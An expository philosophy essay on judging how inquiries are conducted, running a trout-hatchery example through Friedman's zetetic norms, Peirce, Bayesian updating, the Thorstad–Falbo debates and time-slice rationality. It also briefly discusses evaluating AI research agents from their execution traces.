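# Diachronic rationality: judging how an inquiry is conducted

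## What it means to judge how an inquiry was conducted

Diachronic rationality is rationality over time. A synchronic standard concerns a thinker's state at one moment, such as whether her beliefs at noon on Tuesday fit together. A diachronic standard concerns how her states and acts relate across a stretch of time, including how she got from Monday's opinion to Tuesday's. An inquiry is the activity of trying to settle a question, from raising it to closing it. It takes time, and many complaints about inquirers are diachronic, for example that they looked in the wrong place, would not change their minds, or gave up too early.

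Suppose trout are dying at a hatchery, and the owner asks two investigators, Ruth and Daniel, to find the cause independently. There are four possible explanations: copper leaching from a newly fitted pipe, a gill parasite, low oxygen in the water, or something nobody has thought of. On the first morning, both investigators learn that the deaths began in the tank nearest the new pipe. Daniel, who already suspected the pipe, writes "copper" in his report and investigates no further. Ruth notices that this tank is also the most crowded, so a parasite or low oxygen might also have killed fish there first. She checks the oxygen logs, which are normal, then examines gill samples under a microscope and finds no parasites. Finally, she puts healthy fish into two clean tanks, one supplied by the new pipe and one by the old, and only the fish in the tank on the new pipe die. She also writes "copper"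 in her report, and both investigators are right.

Outcome evaluation means judging an inquiry by its final answer or score, and by that measure the two reports tie. Process evaluation means judging it by the steps that led to the answer, and by that measure Ruth's is far better. She and Daniel differed on three decisions that come up in every inquiry. The first is where to search. Ruth checked the logs and the gills, where she could have found evidence for a rival to her favourite explanation, while Daniel didn't search. The second is how to revise a view in light of evidence, and Daniel treated a suggestive fact as conclusive. The third is when to stop. Daniel stopped at the first favourable sign, while Ruth continued until she had tested the rivals she could name.

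Philosophers have mostly studied the end of this sequence. Jane Friedman's *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020) represents an inquiry as a timeline with three points, at which someone opens a question, begins actively investigating it, and settles it. Traditional epistemic norms are standards for what to believe given one's evidence, and Friedman observes that they cluster around the last point. She uses the term "zetetic norms", or norms of inquiry, for standards that cover the whole timeline, from what to be curious about to which experiment to run. She adds that an inquirer can settle a question, in her sense, by coming to believe a false answer.

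Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, drew a similar distinction for rationality in general. *Inquiry under bounds*, on The Brains Blog, recounts that he contrasted substantive rationality, which concerns the attitudes an inquiry produces, with procedural rationality, which concerns the process that produces them. Simon had in mind agents with limited abilities, for whom thinking takes time and effort. If a new pipe costs less than an afternoon with a microscope, and nobody would mind losing a few more trout, Daniel might be sensible to replace the pipe on a hunch. Judging a process therefore requires knowing what resources the tests would take and how much harm a mistake would do.

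### Luck, and why outcomes mislead

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* sets out a distinction that Mylan Engel drew in 1992 between evidential and veritic luck. Evidential luck is luck in having the evidence. For example, a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that he is the bank's president. She is lucky to have seen his face, but given that evidence it is no accident that she is right, and she knows who robbed her. Veritic luck is the damaging kind, where the belief is true only by luck given the evidence the person has. Daniel had this kind of luck. If the hatchery's oxygen logger was running only because a trainee forgot to switch it off, Ruth had evidential luck, which makes her inquiry no worse.

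Duncan Pritchard redefined veritic luck in terms of method instead of evidence. On his version, a belief is veritically lucky if it is true but would be false in nearly all nearby possible situations in which the person forms it in the same way. This suggests testing Daniel's method by imagining it used at a hundred other hatcheries and counting the errors. But this test can miss some lucky beliefs. The encyclopedia reports that Avram Hiller and Ram Neta constructed a case in which a belief stays true in every nearby situation, for reasons the believer knows nothing about, but is still lucky. Suppose every hatchery in the county had received pipe from the same bad batch. Daniel would then have a perfect record, but an owner in the next county would be unwise to hire him on the basis of that record.

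Outcomes are still useful evidence of how well an inquiry was conducted. They are often easy to check, and a better process should produce more right answers over many varied inquiries. But they are harder to rely on when judging a single inquiry, or when nobody knows the answer yet, as is normal in research.

Knowing how a decision turned out can also bias people's judgment of it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a well-known 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 online participants instead of the original 20. Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He, or in some versions his physician, decides to go ahead. Some participants then learned that the operation succeeded and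 others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision. The decision-maker had the same information beforehand in both cases, yet participants who heard of a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). A decision about surgery is not an inquiry, but anyone who judges Ruth and Daniel's conduct already knowing that the pipe was to blame has reason to worry about the same bias.

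### Credence, and one small calculation

To say how far the news about the first deaths should have moved Daniel, we need a finer notion than belief and disbelief. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. Probabilism, which is synchronic, requires that at any one time, credences in a full set of exclusive possibilities be non-negative and sum to 1, and that the credence in any broader claim equal the total for the possibilities it covers. Conditionalization, which is diachronic, requires that after someone learns some evidence, their new credence in a claim equal their old credence in it given that evidence. In practice, one sets the credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

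Suppose both investigators start with a credence of 0.40 in copper, 0.30 in a parasite, 0.20 in low oxygen and 0.10 in something else. They think there is a 90% chance that the deaths begin in the tank by the pipe if copper is the cause, and a 60% chance on each of the other explanations, because of the crowding. The 0.40 for copper therefore splits into 0.36 (copper, with the first deaths by the pipe) and 0.04 (copper, with the first deaths elsewhere). The remaining 0.60 splits into 0.36 and 0.24 in the same way. The news that the deaths began by the pipe rules out the 0.04 and the 0.24. The remaining credences add up to 0.72, so the investigators divide each by 0.72 to make the total 1 again. Their credence in copper is now 0.36/0.72, or 0.50.

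Ruth goes on. Suppose the oxygen logs rule out low oxygen but don't help distinguish between the other explanations, and the gill samples likewise rule out a parasite.

| Explanation | At the start | After news of the first deaths | After the oxygen logs | After the gill samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Parasite | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Low oxygen | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
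| Something else | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The sign that satisfied Daniel was worth a move from 0.40 to 0.50. He went from 0.40 to something near 1. A synchronic check would miss the fault, because a credence of 1 in copper and 0 in everything else sums to 1 perfectly well. It appears only when someone sets his earlier credences, his later ones and the evidence side by side. (Some philosophers deny that there are any genuinely diachronic norms of rationality, and would have to describe Daniel's mistake in another way.)

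The table also shows how a good inquiry can reach a false answer. If there had been no spare tanks for the final trial, Ruth might reasonably have reported copper as the cause with a credence of 0.86. If her credences are well calibrated, about one in seven such reports is mistaken. If the cause were actually an unknown virus, her answer would be false, but she would have conducted the inquiry just as well.

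Much of how an inquiry is conducted falls outside conditionalization. The rule does not limit a thinker's initial credences. If Daniel had begun with a credence of 0.95 in copper, he could have followed the rule and ended at about 0.97 on the same evidence. It also gives no guidance on where to look or when to stop. A more scrupulous Daniel could have reported "copper, even odds" and ended his inquiry there without violating the rule.

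Would anything be wrong with that inquiry? Arianna Falbo's *The Zetetic* discusses a similar case, adapted from Flores and Woodard. Claudia reads on a blog about fad diets that coconut oil in coffee is healthy, believes it without looking further, and happens to be right. People criticize Claudia, and some philosophers take the criticism as a sign that there are epistemic norms on gathering evidence. Falbo considers the reply that Claudia's only fault is an unjustified belief, and that nobody would have grounds to complain if she had suspended judgment. But the hatchery owner seems to have grounds to complain, because he paid to learn a cause and received a coin toss. Philosophers dispute whether his complaint is epistemic or merely practical, and Friedman even argues that the norms of inquiry conflict with the usual norms of belief.

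### Peirce on settling belief

A much older account, *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) by the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, treats inquiry as a process. It describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that works as a habit and guides action. Peirce uses "inquiry" to mean the struggle to get from doubt to belief. Inquiry begins with real doubt, which writing down a question is not enough to create, and it ends when the doubt ends. He therefore concludes that its sole object is to settle opinion. In his view, a firm opinion satisfies people completely whether it is true or false, even though they imagine that they want a true one.

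By that measure, Daniel's inquiry ended successfully in the car. Peirce then compares four ways of settling belief to see which hold up.

The method of tenacity is to pick an answer and avoid whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce declines to call such people irrational, but he thinks their method fails because they keep meeting others who believe differently and whose opinions look as good as their own. Under the method of authority, a state or priesthood fixes belief for everyone, by teaching and if necessary by terror. This works better and for longer than tenacity, but no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some people will notice that other countries and other centuries believed otherwise. The a priori method is to settle on what seems "agreeable to reason", as Plato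 did when he held that the distances between the celestial spheres match the lengths of strings that produce harmonious chords. Peirce thinks this turns inquiry into something like taste, which follows fashion.

All three methods make belief depend on something other than the facts, and Peirce says that for many people, seeing that one of their beliefs was settled this way is enough to make them doubt it again. If someone tells Daniel that the crowded tank would probably have gone first anyway, he may turn the car round. The method of science is supposed to fix this by making belief depend on real things that our thinking does not affect, so that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it would reach the same conclusion. Peirce concedes that the method cannot prove its assumption that such things exist. He answers, among other points, that practising this method, unlike the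 others, does not lead people to doubt it.

Peirce prefers science because people do, on reflection, want their opinions to coincide with the fact, and only this method has any tendency to bring that about. This is in tension with his claim that people seek only to settle their opinions. His more important point for process evaluation is that science alone of the four methods "presents any distinction of a right and a wrong way". A man who shuts out all contrary influence cannot be practicing tenacity incorrectly, since whatever he thinks necessary to it is necessary, but an experimenter can do science badly, and it takes further investigation to find out whether she has.

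Peirce also has a standard for judging single steps. He holds that an inference is valid if the habit of mind behind it generally yields true conclusions from true premises, whether or not this particular conclusion is true. He applied this sort of criticism even to Kepler, who in his telling found the orbit of Mars by blundering through twenty-two irrational hypotheses until he ran out of others. Peirce thought a mind trained in modern logic would have tried the right curve almost at once.

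### Research agents and their traces

Peirce had to reconstruct Kepler's route from what survived of it, and anyone judging a human inquirer is in much the same position, relying on notebooks and memory. A research agent, which is a language model that chooses and carries out many research steps with tools such as search, code and experiments, can be judged from a step-by-step record of what it wrote, did and received back. This record is called a trace. The software that prompts the model, runs its tool calls and records the results is called its scaffold, or in some papers its harness. If Daniel were a research agent, his trace would contain one observation, no request for the oxygen logs, and a final answer, and a reader could point to the line where he stopped. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) gives a procedure for reading traces. It separates what the agent produced,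 such as reflections and tool inputs, from what came back from outside, such as tool outputs and error messages, and then checks at each step whether the commitment implied by the agent's behaviour agrees with either.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions doesn't fully record its reasons. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) points out that when an agent simply plans and iterates, it is hard to trace which evidence changed which belief. The paper proposes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which has the agent enter each hypothesis in a registry and link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. In the trial runs, every hypothesis that the agent initially gave a credence above 0.7 ended up "supported". The paper suggests that either the agent reserved high credences for hypotheses that deserved them, or it never tested those hypotheses hard enough to overturn them.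 The agent would resemble Ruth in the first case and Daniel in the second, and we would have to look at how severe the tests were to know which.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how people should inquire and how they do. Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a fault and whether it lies in the search or only in the resulting belief, but not how common it is. Mathematics can identify the best rule for searching or stopping once someone has specified the resources that searching takes, the probabilities and the goal, but the results depend on how accurately these describe the problem. Studies of human inquirers can show what people do when they search and revise, and whether those who follow a recommended procedure get more right answers.

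A controlled experiment can isolate a cause of a research agent's conduct: researchers change the scaffold or the instructions, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the conduct changes. Scoring the traces of many runs shows how often a pattern of conduct occurs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) labels each step of a run as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and counts patterns such as a result the agent gathered and then ignored. A language model did the labelling, so the counts are only as reliable as its labels. Case reports, in which researchers follow one agent through an open-ended problem, can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to score and the circumstances that led to it, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate how often the failure occurs.

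## Philosophical arguments about the norms of inquiry

The hatchery owner's complaint about Daniel could mean that Daniel was irrational, like someone who believes two contradictory claims. In that case, he did badly whatever the trout were worth. Or it could mean that he thought well enough but lacked practical sense, like a builder who takes off a roof without checking the forecast. His fault would then be smaller if the trout were worth less, and there may be no fault at all if nobody wanted them.

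One well-known theory of rational belief favours the second reading. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee set it out in 1985 and called it evidentialism. David Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, quotes their definition, on which an attitude to a claim (belief, say, or suspended judgment) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it "fits the evidence" that the person has at that time. Evidence she would have found by looking doesn't count, and neither does her reason for not looking. The scrupulous Daniel who reports "copper, even odds" after one morning and goes home is therefore fully justified. Feldman accepted this. In 2000 he called evidentialism "a theory about synchronic rationality" and denied that it covers how to conduct an inquiry over time. (Philosophers who deny that there are any diachronic norms, a view known as time-slice rationality, go further.)

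Hilary Kornblith had already described a case that challenges this view in 1983. A headstrong young physicist presents a theory, a senior colleague raises an objection, and the physicist, who cannot bear criticism, ignores it. Suppose the objection is devastating, but he resents it so much that he takes none of it in. The objection is then not part of his evidence, so his belief in the theory fits his evidence as well as it did before. By Feldman and Conee's definition, the belief is still justified, and he has kept it justified by not listening. Kornblith thought the belief was unjustified, because the physicist keeps it only by behaving irresponsibly.

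An evidentialist can answer that the physicist at least noticed that someone senior objected, which is some evidence against the theory. But he wouldn't have had that evidence if he had walked out before the questions. A stronger answer is to agree that he behaved badly but deny that this makes his belief faulty. Kornblith's case makes it very plausible that he behaved badly, but a further argument is needed to show that his belief was faulty too.

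### Friedman's window count

Kornblith's physicist ignores information he should have taken in. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, instead considers someone who is right to ignore information, and argues from this case that the usual norms of belief are mistaken.

She imagines that she works in the window business and needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour she could also learn many other things by looking at passers-by or reasoning from what she already knows. She could work out the time in Shanghai, for example, or whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. But if she does much of this, she will lose count.

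Two norms bear on her hour. Friedman calls the first the Zetetic Instrumental Principle, or ZIP: if one "wants to figure out Q?", where Q? is some question, then one "ought to take the necessary means to figuring out Q?". The second, which she labels EPa, is a norm of belief. Under EPa, anyone whose evidence for a claim p is "excellent" at a time t "is permitted to judge p at t", where judging is just forming a belief. EPa is weak, since it only gives permission, and Friedman knows of no epistemologist who explicitly denies it. The two norms conflict as follows.

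1. Friedman can't put the count off any longer. By ZIP, she ought to count windows attentively for the next hour.
2. If someone ought to do a thing, she is not permitted to leave it undone.
3. Past a certain point, drawing conclusions about other matters is incompatible with counting attentively, so drawing them is a way of leaving the count undone.
4. During that hour, then, she is not permitted to form some of the beliefs for which she has excellent evidence.
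5. By EPa, she is permitted to form any of them.

If ZIP and EPa are norms of the same kind, steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Friedman doesn't break EPa by counting, because EPa doesn't require her to think about Shanghai. Many epistemologists also accept a stronger norm, that one ought to believe whatever one has excellent evidence for. Under that norm, she would have to break either it or ZIP every time she concentrated.

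The argument depends on a deadline and on human limits. Friedman grants that a creature with far greater powers of recording and processing might count the windows and take in the whole street at once. The argument also depends on how firm the permission in EPa is. Perhaps permission to believe lapses when a more important inquiry requires one's attention, much as a permit to park outside one's house lapses when the fire brigade needs the space. Friedman considers this in a footnote and replies that, on many occasions, people would then not be permitted, all things considered, to believe what they have excellent evidence for, and that this would already be a large change to epistemology as currently practised.

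The easiest way out is to deny that ZIP is an epistemic norm, since it tells people to take the means to their ends, which sounds like ordinary practical advice. Friedman answers that people who follow ZIP do so to gain knowledge, and that many epistemologists already think epistemic norms in general are instrumental. She finds it arbitrary to apply epistemic norms only from the moment a belief forms. She also asks why anybody should conform to norms of belief if their purpose isn't to help people inquire.

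Friedman must therefore give up either ZIP or the blanket permission in EPa, and she leans towards giving up the permission. She admits that this has a drawback. Suppose a diner should be working out her share of the bill, but instead listens to the next table and learns that someone there had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. She now knows this, but on Friedman's view she made an epistemic mistake in learning it. So either a person can know something without being justified in believing it, or she can have a justified belief that she was not permitted to form. Friedman is not entirely comfortable with this position, but she thinks the alternatives are worse.

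If Daniel wanted to figure out what was killing the trout, and figuring something out takes more than reaching the right answer, then testing the rival explanations was a necessary means and ZIP implies that he ought to have done it. If a true belief is enough, a correct guess would do. Friedman stays neutral on whether it is enough. If Daniel wanted only his fee, ZIP doesn't apply to him, so the owner can't use it to show that he was irrational.

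### Two questions, or two kinds of norm

Thorstad agrees that there is a tension between norms of inquiry and norms of belief, but he thinks Friedman finds a contradiction only because she treats norms about beliefs as norms about how to acquire them. In one of his cases, Holmes, a keen ornithologist, is interviewing a witness to a murder when he sees a bird flying strangely outside. He stops listening to watch the bird and forms a well-supported belief about why it flies that way. The permissive norm of belief could mean that Holmes may begin an inquiry that will lead him to this belief, or that he may hold the belief given his evidence. Thorstad rejects the first norm because it conflicts with ZIP, and keeps the second, which is what evidentialists said they meant. Holmes's belief can therefore be rational even though his inquiry was irrational, because the two judgments are about different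 things.

Moral philosophers have long made a similar distinction between an intention and the procedure that produced it. In Thorstad's example, a woman named Mudge passes a drowning child, flips a coin to decide whether to save him, and saves him when it lands heads. She ought to have formed that intention, but not by flipping a coin. In a second case, a lone lifeguard sees a dozen swimmers in a riptide and goes straight for the nearest, although what she could see from the beach favoured saving someone else first. Going for the nearest is the right procedure when seconds matter, but here it produced the wrong intention.

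On this approach we can condemn the physicist's refusal to listen without condemning his belief. Friedman anticipated something like this and objected that people would then be allowed to have beliefs they were not allowed to form, which she calls "an uncomfortable set of normative verdicts". Thorstad replies, in effect, that the verdicts can be uncomfortable without contradicting each other, and he seems to be right. A student who skips a lecture to read a novel shouldn't have been reading it, but she does nothing wrong by remembering the plot. Thorstad's other main argument is that it would take an enormous amount of evidence to show that epistemologists have been badly wrong for half a century. This is weaker, because they might have been.

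Arianna Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, doubts that norms of inquiry can be neatly separated from norms of evidence. Her example is Enzo, a rude scientist whose colleagues dislike him. He has overwhelming evidence of this, but dwelling on it would send him into a depression and end his research, so by wishful thinking he comes to believe he is the friendliest person in the lab. His work flourishes. If norms of inquiry can apply to an inquirer's beliefs as well as his actions, they favour this belief even though it violates the norms of evidence. Thorstad discusses a similar case and says that shielding oneself from the evidence may be a rational strategy, but that the resulting belief is still irrational. Whether that answers Falbo depends on whether a norm of inquiry can ever require a state of mind.

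Enzo's case is a bigger problem for Friedman. If every epistemic norm gets its authority from helping inquiry, it is hard to say what is epistemically wrong with a delusion that helps inquiry. Falbo considers the reply that Enzo also has a general interest in believing truths, and answers that Enzo would reasonably put the questions he cares about first. Since the delusion lets him answer more of those questions, it may even give him more true beliefs.

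Falbo proposes that norms of inquiry are practical. Someone who wants to make a gourmet dinner has reason to go to the grocery store, and someone who wants a thriving vegetable garden has reason to water it, but nobody infers that there are special gastronomic and horticultural kinds of rationality. Shopping and watering are means to these people's ends, just as counting windows is a means to knowing how many there are. Falbo also cites a worry from Sophie Horowitz. If everything that promotes inquiry is epistemically required, then eating a sandwich will sometimes be epistemically required, because people inquire better when they are not hungry.

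Christoph Kelp responds to the analogy by arguing that inquiry, unlike grocery shopping, has a built-in aim. Someone can go to the grocery store for laundry detergent, with no thought of dinner, but no one can inquire without trying to find something out. A detective who examines a bloodstained wall through a magnifying glass, with no interest in who did it, is only pretending to inquire. Kelp argues that an activity with a built-in aim has norms of its own, as chess does. Falbo replies that baseball and Pokémon would then have their own kinds of normativity too.

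The gardening analogy does show that an epistemic goal is not enough to make a norm epistemic. It doesn't answer Friedman's other question, which is where norms of belief get their authority if not from inquiry. Also, a practical norm isn't necessarily optional. For Falbo, someone can be an epistemically rational believer and a practically irrational inquirer at the same time, and that describes the scrupulous Daniel well. His conduct was a failure of rationality if he had, or should have had, the goal of finding the cause.

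In *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, David Domínguez presents the dispute as a dilemma. Anyone who accepts Friedman's reasons for merging the two sets of norms has to rewrite the norms of belief and explain why epistemologists misjudged them for so long. Those who find the rewriting unacceptable have to show that the reasons for merging are inadequate. Domínguez takes the second option, partly by arguing that the rewriting would go further than Friedman expects.

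Domínguez compares two people who look up a film. Erika, out for a stroll, checks the cinema's reliable website on her phone and learns that her favourite movie is on at eight. Eric is an estate agent with buyers arriving in five minutes. He should be checking the property for problems, but he looks up the same film on the same website, forms the same belief, and runs out of time to check the bathroom. Eric obviously did something wrong. If ZIP is an epistemic norm, he was epistemically forbidden to form a belief that Erika was free to form on identical evidence. Friedman could reply that the order of priority among a person's open questions is itself an epistemic matter. Domínguez answers that practical circumstances settle that order, so whether people may believe what the website says would depend on their appointments.

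In another of Domínguez's cases, a schoolboy named Marcus is sitting on a bench to avoid an assignment due the next day. He sees a man run into number 12, and when police chasing a pickpocket arrive, he tells them where the man went. The police are permitted to believe him if he shows no sign of lying or poor eyesight, regardless of his neglected homework. But if ZIP is epistemic, Marcus wasn't permitted to form the belief he shares with them. Friedman might reply that people may assert whatever they know, however they came to know it. Domínguez thinks this doesn't explain why it is acceptable to pass on information that one wasn't permitted to acquire.

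A more recent reply, Leonardo Flamini's *On instrumental zetetic normativity* (online December 2025), also treats the conflict as one between practical and epistemic norms, but distinguishes reasons from duties. Flamini argues that our reasons to inquire can derive from epistemic considerations, practical ones or both, whereas our duties to inquire are only ever practical. On that view, Ruth could have an epistemic reason to look at the gills, because she would learn something, but any duty to look would be practical, arising for example from having taken the job.

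### When to ask, when to check again, when to look further

Philosophers have also proposed particular norms of inquiry, and these can be tested on cases without first deciding whether they are epistemic or practical.

The ignorance norm forbids inquiring into a question when one already knows the answer. Its defenders, including Friedman, point out that violating the norm aloud sounds odd. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, gives the example "I know Mario collects coins, but does Mario collect coins?" But suppose Ruth knows from her trial with the two clean tanks that the new pipe is to blame. The owner is about to dig up two hundred metres of it, so she runs the trial again. Double-checking here looks like good practice, yet the ignorance norm forbids it. Several philosophers, including Elise Woodard, have criticized the norm.

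Domínguez describes two ways to make sense of double-checking while holding that it is irrational to reopen a settled question. On the first, a person who double-checks no longer knows the answer, because knowing requires more when more is at stake. Ruth would have known on Monday and stopped knowing on Tuesday, when the owner hired a digger, although her evidence about the fish had not changed. On the second, she has moved to a new question, such as whether she really knows that the pipe is to blame. This may be true of some people who double-check, but it fits Ruth poorly, because putting fish into tanks is an unlikely way to investigate her own state of mind.

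Still, something is wrong with a man who goes back forty times to check whether he locked the door. The ignorance norm explains what is wrong with the fortieth check, but it has the drawback of ruling out the second check as well.

Under Christopher Willard-Kyle's knowledge norm, one should inquire into a question only if one already knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. In Falbo's example, Gertrude violates this norm by wondering why Bertrand Russell quit smoking. He never quit, so every direct answer to her question is false. The norm would explain why it is odd to say "I don't know that Russell quit smoking, but why did he quit?" It would also explain what is wrong when Leslie demands to know why Victoria is brewing kombucha in her room, learns that Victoria isn't, and then says that she doesn't know that Victoria is brewing any but is still curious why she is. Dennis Whitcomb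 and Jared Millson defend a weaker norm, which Gertrude also violates, requiring only that the inquirer's background knowledge entail that there is a true answer.

Falbo thinks both norms are too strict, because people often begin an inquiry confused and use it to get out of their confusion. If Gertrude has strong but misleading evidence that Russell quit, asking why he did is a good way for her to discover that he didn't. The hatchery owner might have begun by asking what in the water was killing his trout. If the cause had been a parasite on the gills, his question would have had no true answer, and the way to find that out would have been to test the water. Falbo also objects that Willard-Kyle's norm covers only unconditional questions, though people often ask conditional ones, such as "If Russell quit, why did he?"

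A defender of the knowledge norm could say that Gertrude broke it blamelessly, as a driver with a faulty speedometer breaks the speed limit. That is a fair way to classify her, but it makes the norm less useful as a guide. Gertrude thinks she knows that Russell quit, so if she tried to follow the norm, she would still go ahead.

Falbo proposes an improvement norm instead, on which inquiry into a question is permissible only if it is not rational for the inquirer to be sure that inquiring won't improve her epistemic position on the question. Besides learning the answer, improvement includes becoming more confident, understanding the matter better, and finding out that the question rested on a mistake. Gertrude may therefore inquire, unless she has overwhelming evidence that Russell kept smoking. Ruth may repeat her trial, because a second result could make her more confident. Falbo concedes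 that the norm is fairly weak. It states only a necessary condition, and even the man at the door might become slightly more confident from his fortieth visit. To explain why he should stop, one probably has to mention what else he could do with his time.

None of these norms obliges anyone to look for more evidence. Flores and Woodard, from whom Falbo adapted the case of Claudia and her coconut oil, hold that there are epistemic norms on gathering evidence. Thorstad used to accept a duty of this sort. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, he follows Richard Hall and Charles Johnson, who argued in 1998 for an epistemic duty to seek more evidence, and he explains the duty by the value of true belief. He also cites Thomas Kelly's more mixed view. According to Kelly, someone can have both an epistemic reason to look up tomorrow's weather, since she will then have true beliefs about it, and a non-epistemic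 one, since she will know whether to take a coat.

Claudia's case gives only weak support for an epistemic duty to gather evidence, since her one fault may be that she believed something on poor evidence. If the blog post had been about something with no practical stakes, such as what a long-dead duke put in his coffee, nobody would mind if she left the question open. Kornblith's physicist would still be open to criticism if he suspended judgment about his theory and went on ignoring objections. But his obligation to listen may come from his paid job and the colleagues who rely on him. So the cases give some support for a duty to gather evidence, but less for the claim that the duty is epistemic.

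### Thorstad's account of bounded inquiry

By the time of his book *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad had given up on epistemic norms of inquiry altogether. Syndicate, a website that publishes symposia on books, has carried responses to it from three philosophers, with Thorstad's replies. One of the three, Alexandra Peláez, summarizes his reasons. People inquire for all sorts of purposes, such as planning a picnic. They criticize inquiries in practical terms, saying for instance that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. And we can explain how inquiry works without positing any special epistemic norms for it. (The second reason relies on the same sort of evidence that persuades Flores and Woodard of the opposite, namely how people criticize one another.)

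He replaces them with a form of consequentialism, which he states in three parts in his replies on Syndicate. A step in an inquiry is right if and only if it is the best one available, and how good it is depends on the goods it promotes, which include knowledge, understanding and others such as well-being. The step is rational if it is right and the inquirer takes it in response to the reasons she has. Her reasons depend on her total evidence, so facts beyond her reach and her own unsupported opinions don't count. Ruth's trip to the microscope was rational if, on what she knew that morning, it was the best use of the next hour and she went for that reason. It might not have been rational if the owner had said that he would replace the pipe anyway and didn't much care about the cause.

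Inquirers have little time, imperfect memories and limited powers of calculation, so their best available step is often a crude one. (Working out which step is best also takes time, which threatens a regress.) Thorstad uses these limits to defend some habits that psychologists have treated as biases. One is anchoring and adjustment, in which people estimate a quantity by starting from some value and adjusting it as they consider more information. He argues that this can be a sensible tradeoff between accuracy and effort. Another is how people perform on the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which they choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Their choices are often logically incorrect, but he argues that many of them are good ways of gathering evidence about which things tend to occur together. He doesn't claim that people are always rational, and he wants to avoid a theory that would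 make irrationality nearly impossible.

Peláez objects that the account leaves out what makes an inquiry good as an inquiry. Someone who investigates a conspiracy theory may be wasting his time, but he can still do it well or badly, depending on whether he uses reliable sources and weighs the counterevidence. Those standards seem to apply whether or not he should have started. Thorstad replies that he can accept this as a claim about what makes an inquiry good of its kind, but not as a claim about what anyone ought to do. He adds that standards internal to an activity need not be epistemic. In one of Peláez's own examples, a shopper choosing a cereal is deciding what to buy, yet considerations of relevance apply to her too. Thorstad's reply concedes a lot to someone who only wants to grade inquiries, because it allows the conspiracy investigator's inquiry to be graded highly even if he should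 have dropped it.

Z Quanbeck objects that the account is too demanding to support Thorstad's defence of ordinary reasoning. If a rational inquiry has to be the best thing one could be doing, then reading about celebrities is irrational whenever one could be finding out how to help people, and most inquiry is irrational most of the time. Anchoring may well give people fairly accurate estimates for little effort, but that doesn't show that making the estimate was the best thing they could have done. Quanbeck suggests that we need several standards. An inquiry could then be epistemically rational if it tends to produce accurate beliefs, or instrumentally rational if it serves the inquirer's goals, even when it isn't the best use of her time.

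In his reply in the Syndicate symposium, Thorstad separates two complaints about the theory. The first is that the best option is hard to identify. He replies that every theory that tells people to maximize something has this problem, that people can often identify a good option even when they can't identify the best, and that rightness and rationality could come in degrees. The second complaint is that the theory asks for too much sacrifice. He thinks extra standards would make this problem worse. For example, a purely epistemic standard might require everyone to read philosophy while brushing their teeth, as Derek Parfit used to do.

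This joke slightly misses Quanbeck's point, which was that separate standards would explain what anchoring gets right, and they can do that without requiring anything of anyone. Letting rationality come in degrees is the more promising reply. It makes the defence of anchoring more modest, however, because people who anchor would be only fairly rational. Quanbeck would probably already agree with that.

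Jeremy Shipley accepts Thorstad's account of inquiry and asks how far practical considerations should affect belief. He holds that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. He compares calling a belief justified because it is useful to calling a gutter ball a good shot because it pleases more fans than it disappoints. But he thinks that how much evidence a belief needs to be justified can depend on practical and moral matters, such as how bad it would be to be wrong. Thorstad replies that this proposal is compatible with his own view, though he doesn't endorse it. Some critics of such proposals have argued that the stakes affect whether to accept a claim as a basis for action, not whether to believe it.

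If Shipley is right, Ruth's credence of 0.86 before the final trial might have justified her in believing that copper was the cause if only a cheap length of pipe was at stake, but might not have if the owner meant to sue the manufacturer. The consequences of a mistake would then affect whether her belief was justified, as well as whether she should have kept testing, and an evidentialist could no longer assess the belief only by how strongly her evidence supported it.

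## Philosophical arguments about rationality over time

Suppose Daniel tells the hatchery owner on Monday that copper is killing the trout, on Tuesday that it is a parasite, on Wednesday that it is low oxygen, and on Thursday that it is copper after all. He has learned nothing new since Monday. The owner would think him irrational, but if four investigators had each given one of those answers, the owner would only think the case was hard. A natural explanation is that people have to keep their opinions consistent with their own earlier ones, but not with anyone else's.

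Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), rejects that explanation. His own example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea. Hedden compares him with the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt, each of whom holds one of a similar range of views. He thinks it is permissible for them to differ only because they have different evidence, and that their being different people is irrelevant.

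Hedden's view consists of two theses about time-slices, where a time-slice is a person at a moment. Under Synchronicity, the attitudes someone ought to have at a time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times, though her past can still matter through whatever it has left in her mind. Under Impartiality, her beliefs about what she thought yesterday or will think tomorrow bear on what she ought to believe now in the same way as her beliefs about what other people think. So if Ruth finds Monday's readings in her own notebook, she should trust them as much as she would trust a note from an equally careful colleague.

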